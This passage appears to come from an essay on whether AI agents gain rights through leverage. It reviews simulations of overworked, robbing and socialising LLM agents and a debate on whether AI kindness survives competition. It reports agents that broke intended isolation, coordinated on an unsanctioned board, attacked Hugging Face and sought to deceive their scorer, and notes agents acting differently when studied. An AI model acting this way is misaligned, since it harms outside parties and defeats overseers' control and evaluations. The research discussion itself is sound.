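In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (February 2026), Alex Imas, Jeremy Nguyen and Andy Hall tested whether working conditions affect the political views agents express. In 3,680 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro summarized documents as "Worker C" in a team of four. Half of the sessions involved grinding work, in which a manager rejected adequate summaries five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied the fairness of the pay, the manager's manners, and whether poor performers might be shut down and replaced.

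After grinding work, the models were slightly more likely to question the legitimacy of the system they worked in, with a shift of about 2 to 5 percent on a seven-point scale. Pay and manners made no large difference. In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for future instances of themselves. Instances that read notes from grinding sessions also expressed more radical views, even though their own work was light. In one note, Gemini 3 Pro advised its successor to look for ways to appeal against arbitrary rules and, if there were none, to "simply execute the task as given".

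The threat of replacement bears on leverage, but the study measured opinions and gave the agents no chance to win better terms by refusing to work. Discontent alone did little for Russian serfs. The researchers also acknowledge that the models may have been role-playing a badly treated worker.

### Nine robbers and ten party guests

Two experiments from 2024 used older models and simpler worlds. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to recreate Hobbes's state of nature with nine agents running on GPT-3.5. Each agent began with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and ate one unit of food a day. An agent could farm, trade, give something away or rob another. The victim of a robbery could resist or concede. A victim that conceded became the robber's permanent subordinate. The robber could then take its food or land at will and was expected to protect it from others.

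In all four baseline runs, every agent ended up under one ruler. Across 85 runs, robbery made up 39 percent of all actions before there was a single ruler and under 4 percent afterward, while farming rose from 48 to 74 percent.

These agents were fairly evenly matched. An agent's chance of winning a fight was 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is its strength minus its opponent's, and strengths had an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2. In a typical group of nine, the weakest would win about 36 percent of its fights against the strongest. The instructions were to concede only if they were sure they would rarely win, but all except the eventual ruler conceded anyway.

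Rough parity did not protect the agents, largely because of the rules. They could not join forces against a robber, as Hadza hunters and other foragers do to restrain bullies, and they could not leave a superior once they had submitted. The researchers varied the spread of strength, along with traits such as aggressiveness, but most correlations between these settings and the agents' behaviour were below 0.1. Strength had so little effect on who won that even a wider spread may have left the agents nearly equal.

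Limiting the agents' memory had a larger effect. Agents that could remember only the previous day took more than 90 days on average to accept a single ruler, compared with 21 days in the baseline run that the researchers describe in detail. They may have kept fighting because they forgot how often they had lost.

*Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* (Lai, Potter and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated cocktail party for ten Claude 2.1 agents with no assigned roles or goals. Over 30 rounds, the agents chose whom to invite for a conversation, whether to accept, and when to leave. They increasingly talked to the same few partners and formed small clusters. Conversations between close partners drifted away from what the rest of the party was talking about. In a separate game about contributing to a common good, such groups resisted antisocial influence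 better than agents with no shared history.

The guests had nothing to withhold except their company, and nobody could take anything from them by force. The researchers did not vary either condition. The agents could choose whom to associate with because the programmers had allowed it.

### Seven hundred agents in one effort

The largest of these groups formed without anyone planning it. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on computer-security tests and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and over five days sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face,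 a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They wanted to deceive the program they thought would score their work, and hoped to learn more about it from Hugging Face's data.

The temptation to leave the danger to others, which weakens human revolts, seems to have had little effect on these agents. Of the 533 who had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to learn something useful to the others. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods and appointed recruiters to find volunteers. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help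 their peers.

The agents risked less by cooperating than human rebels do. An agent with an impossible task had little to lose, and recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets. A method of fooling the scorer would also have helped all of them. Most of the agents may have been copies of one internal OpenAI model, since Redwood Research, whose staff worked with METR, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. The agents also duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict. METR relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, so the finer details are less certain than the overall scale.

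The incident suggests that the 10,000 striking agents in the earlier example would have little trouble organizing if they could communicate, though the firm could still replace them within an hour. The agents on the message board did not bargain with OpenAI or ask for rights, so their behaviour is evidence about whether agents can act together, but not about what they could gain by doing so.

### Behaviour learned from people

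If the agents in a simulated town vote fairly and respect each other's property, the conditions in the town might have made this worthwhile, or the agents might have learned the habit in training. The human writing they learned from is full of liberal ideals, and developers also trained them to be helpful and polite. They might therefore treat each other liberally even if none of them had any leverage over the others.

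The comparisons between models support this explanation. Sol and Luna made different choices in identical situations, and the five towns diverged under the same rules. These results show that training can matter a lot when conditions are the same, but not that conditions are unimportant.

Models can also inherit illiberal behavior from human writing. That writing describes tyrants, mutinies and desperate people, and a model may act out whichever story seems to fit. GPT-3.5's training data very probably included discussions of Hobbes, whose theory ends in submission to a ruler. The instructions in the GPT-3.5 experiment also told agents to put themselves first, and none of them gave anything away. "Unionize" was one of the words that best distinguished what agents wrote after grinding work from what they wrote after light work, and people often mention unions when they describe grinding jobs.

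Training a model to be agreeable could also make it worse at defending rights. An agreeable agent may respect its neighbours' property but give in to a robber. This might be one reason the nine agents conceded when they still had a fair chance of winning, though poor reasoning could explain it too.

Agents may also behave differently, and perhaps treat each other better, when they detect that someone is studying them. Imas and his colleagues saw clear signs of such awareness in some of their agents' writing.

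### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied what agents could withhold or how hard it was to force them. Only one varied their relative strength, and it did not let them combine against a bully. An experiment to test these conditions would change each one separately while keeping the model the same, then repeat everything with other models.

In *The Delegation Dilemma*'s game, Luna leaders began new exploitation in 20.8 percent of their decisions even when groups were small enough for fair treatment to benefit the leader. Researchers could rerun the game with lost followers impossible to replace in some runs and instantly replaceable in others. If the figure fell to almost zero when followers were irreplaceable, the followers' leverage would be the likely reason. If it barely changed, the model's training or mistakes would better explain the exploitation.

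Researchers could also make leaders spend resources to use force. If guards used up 0.3 of every 0.4 units a leader took, exploiting one follower for a term would bring in 0.49 units instead of 1.96, and the theory's limit on the size of a group that treats its members fairly would rise from 7 to 14. A third version could let followers act together to remove a leader.

The researchers could test whether a right outlasts the condition that produced it by making irreplaceable followers replaceable halfway through a run. If leaders kept treating followers fairly, the agents would have formed something like a norm. The researchers would need to compare these runs with runs where followers were replaceable from the start, because an agreeable model might treat followers fairly in both.

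### Whether inherited values would last

Even if agents inherit liberal values, competition might erode those values. In his 2023 essay "Cosmopolitan values don't come free", the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that AI systems will not care about other kinds of minds unless people work to make them care. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Joe Carlsmith attributes a similar view to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this view, human niceness arose from circumstances peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures. Carlsmith defines niceness as giving some weight to other agents' preferences for their own sake, which would include a wish not to be killed.

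The researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that humans care at least slightly about creatures too weak to affect them. Yudkowsky had listed about ten causes of human kindness, such as the need to trade favours and the habit of using empathy to understand others. Christiano thought so many causes made kindness look less like a fluke, because other minds would probably have several of their own. AI systems, for example, learn to imitate people who are often kind, and are rewarded in training for being kind to humans.

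Soares answered that most of the many ways to care about a weaker being's preferences would turn out badly for it. For example, an AI might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived. But the exchange made him think it slightly more likely that an AI would keep people alive and change them to suit itself.

Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very intelligent and has had little time to remove it since, whereas developers keep training AI systems as the systems become more capable. He doubted that continued training would eliminate kindness unless kindness was a disadvantage in training, but accepted that enough training on cases where it was a serious disadvantage eventually would. Another participant argued that an AI with some kindness would avoid changing itself in ways that removed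 it, but this protects the AI's values only if it controls its own training.

Most of this debate is about how AI would treat humans, but the part about competition also applies to how agents treat each other. Suppose an agent gives a millionth of what it earns to weaker agents and reinvests the rest. After 1,000 rounds of investment, it would be only 0.1 percent behind a selfish rival. If respecting others' rights took 5 percent of its wealth each round, it would have less than half as much as its rival after 14 rounds. Competition would therefore do little to remove small acts of generosity, but it could quickly eliminate agents that respected expensive rights, such as a copy's right to keep running after its job is done.

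People have sometimes acted on their ideals against their own interests, as when British voters paid to end slavery, but Britain was rich enough to afford it. Agents that earn barely enough to pay for their hardware could not afford to do the same. Today, people choose which models to use and how to train them, so an agreeable model has an advantage. If agents chose and trained their own successors, the successors' kindness would depend on what those agents found useful or cared about.
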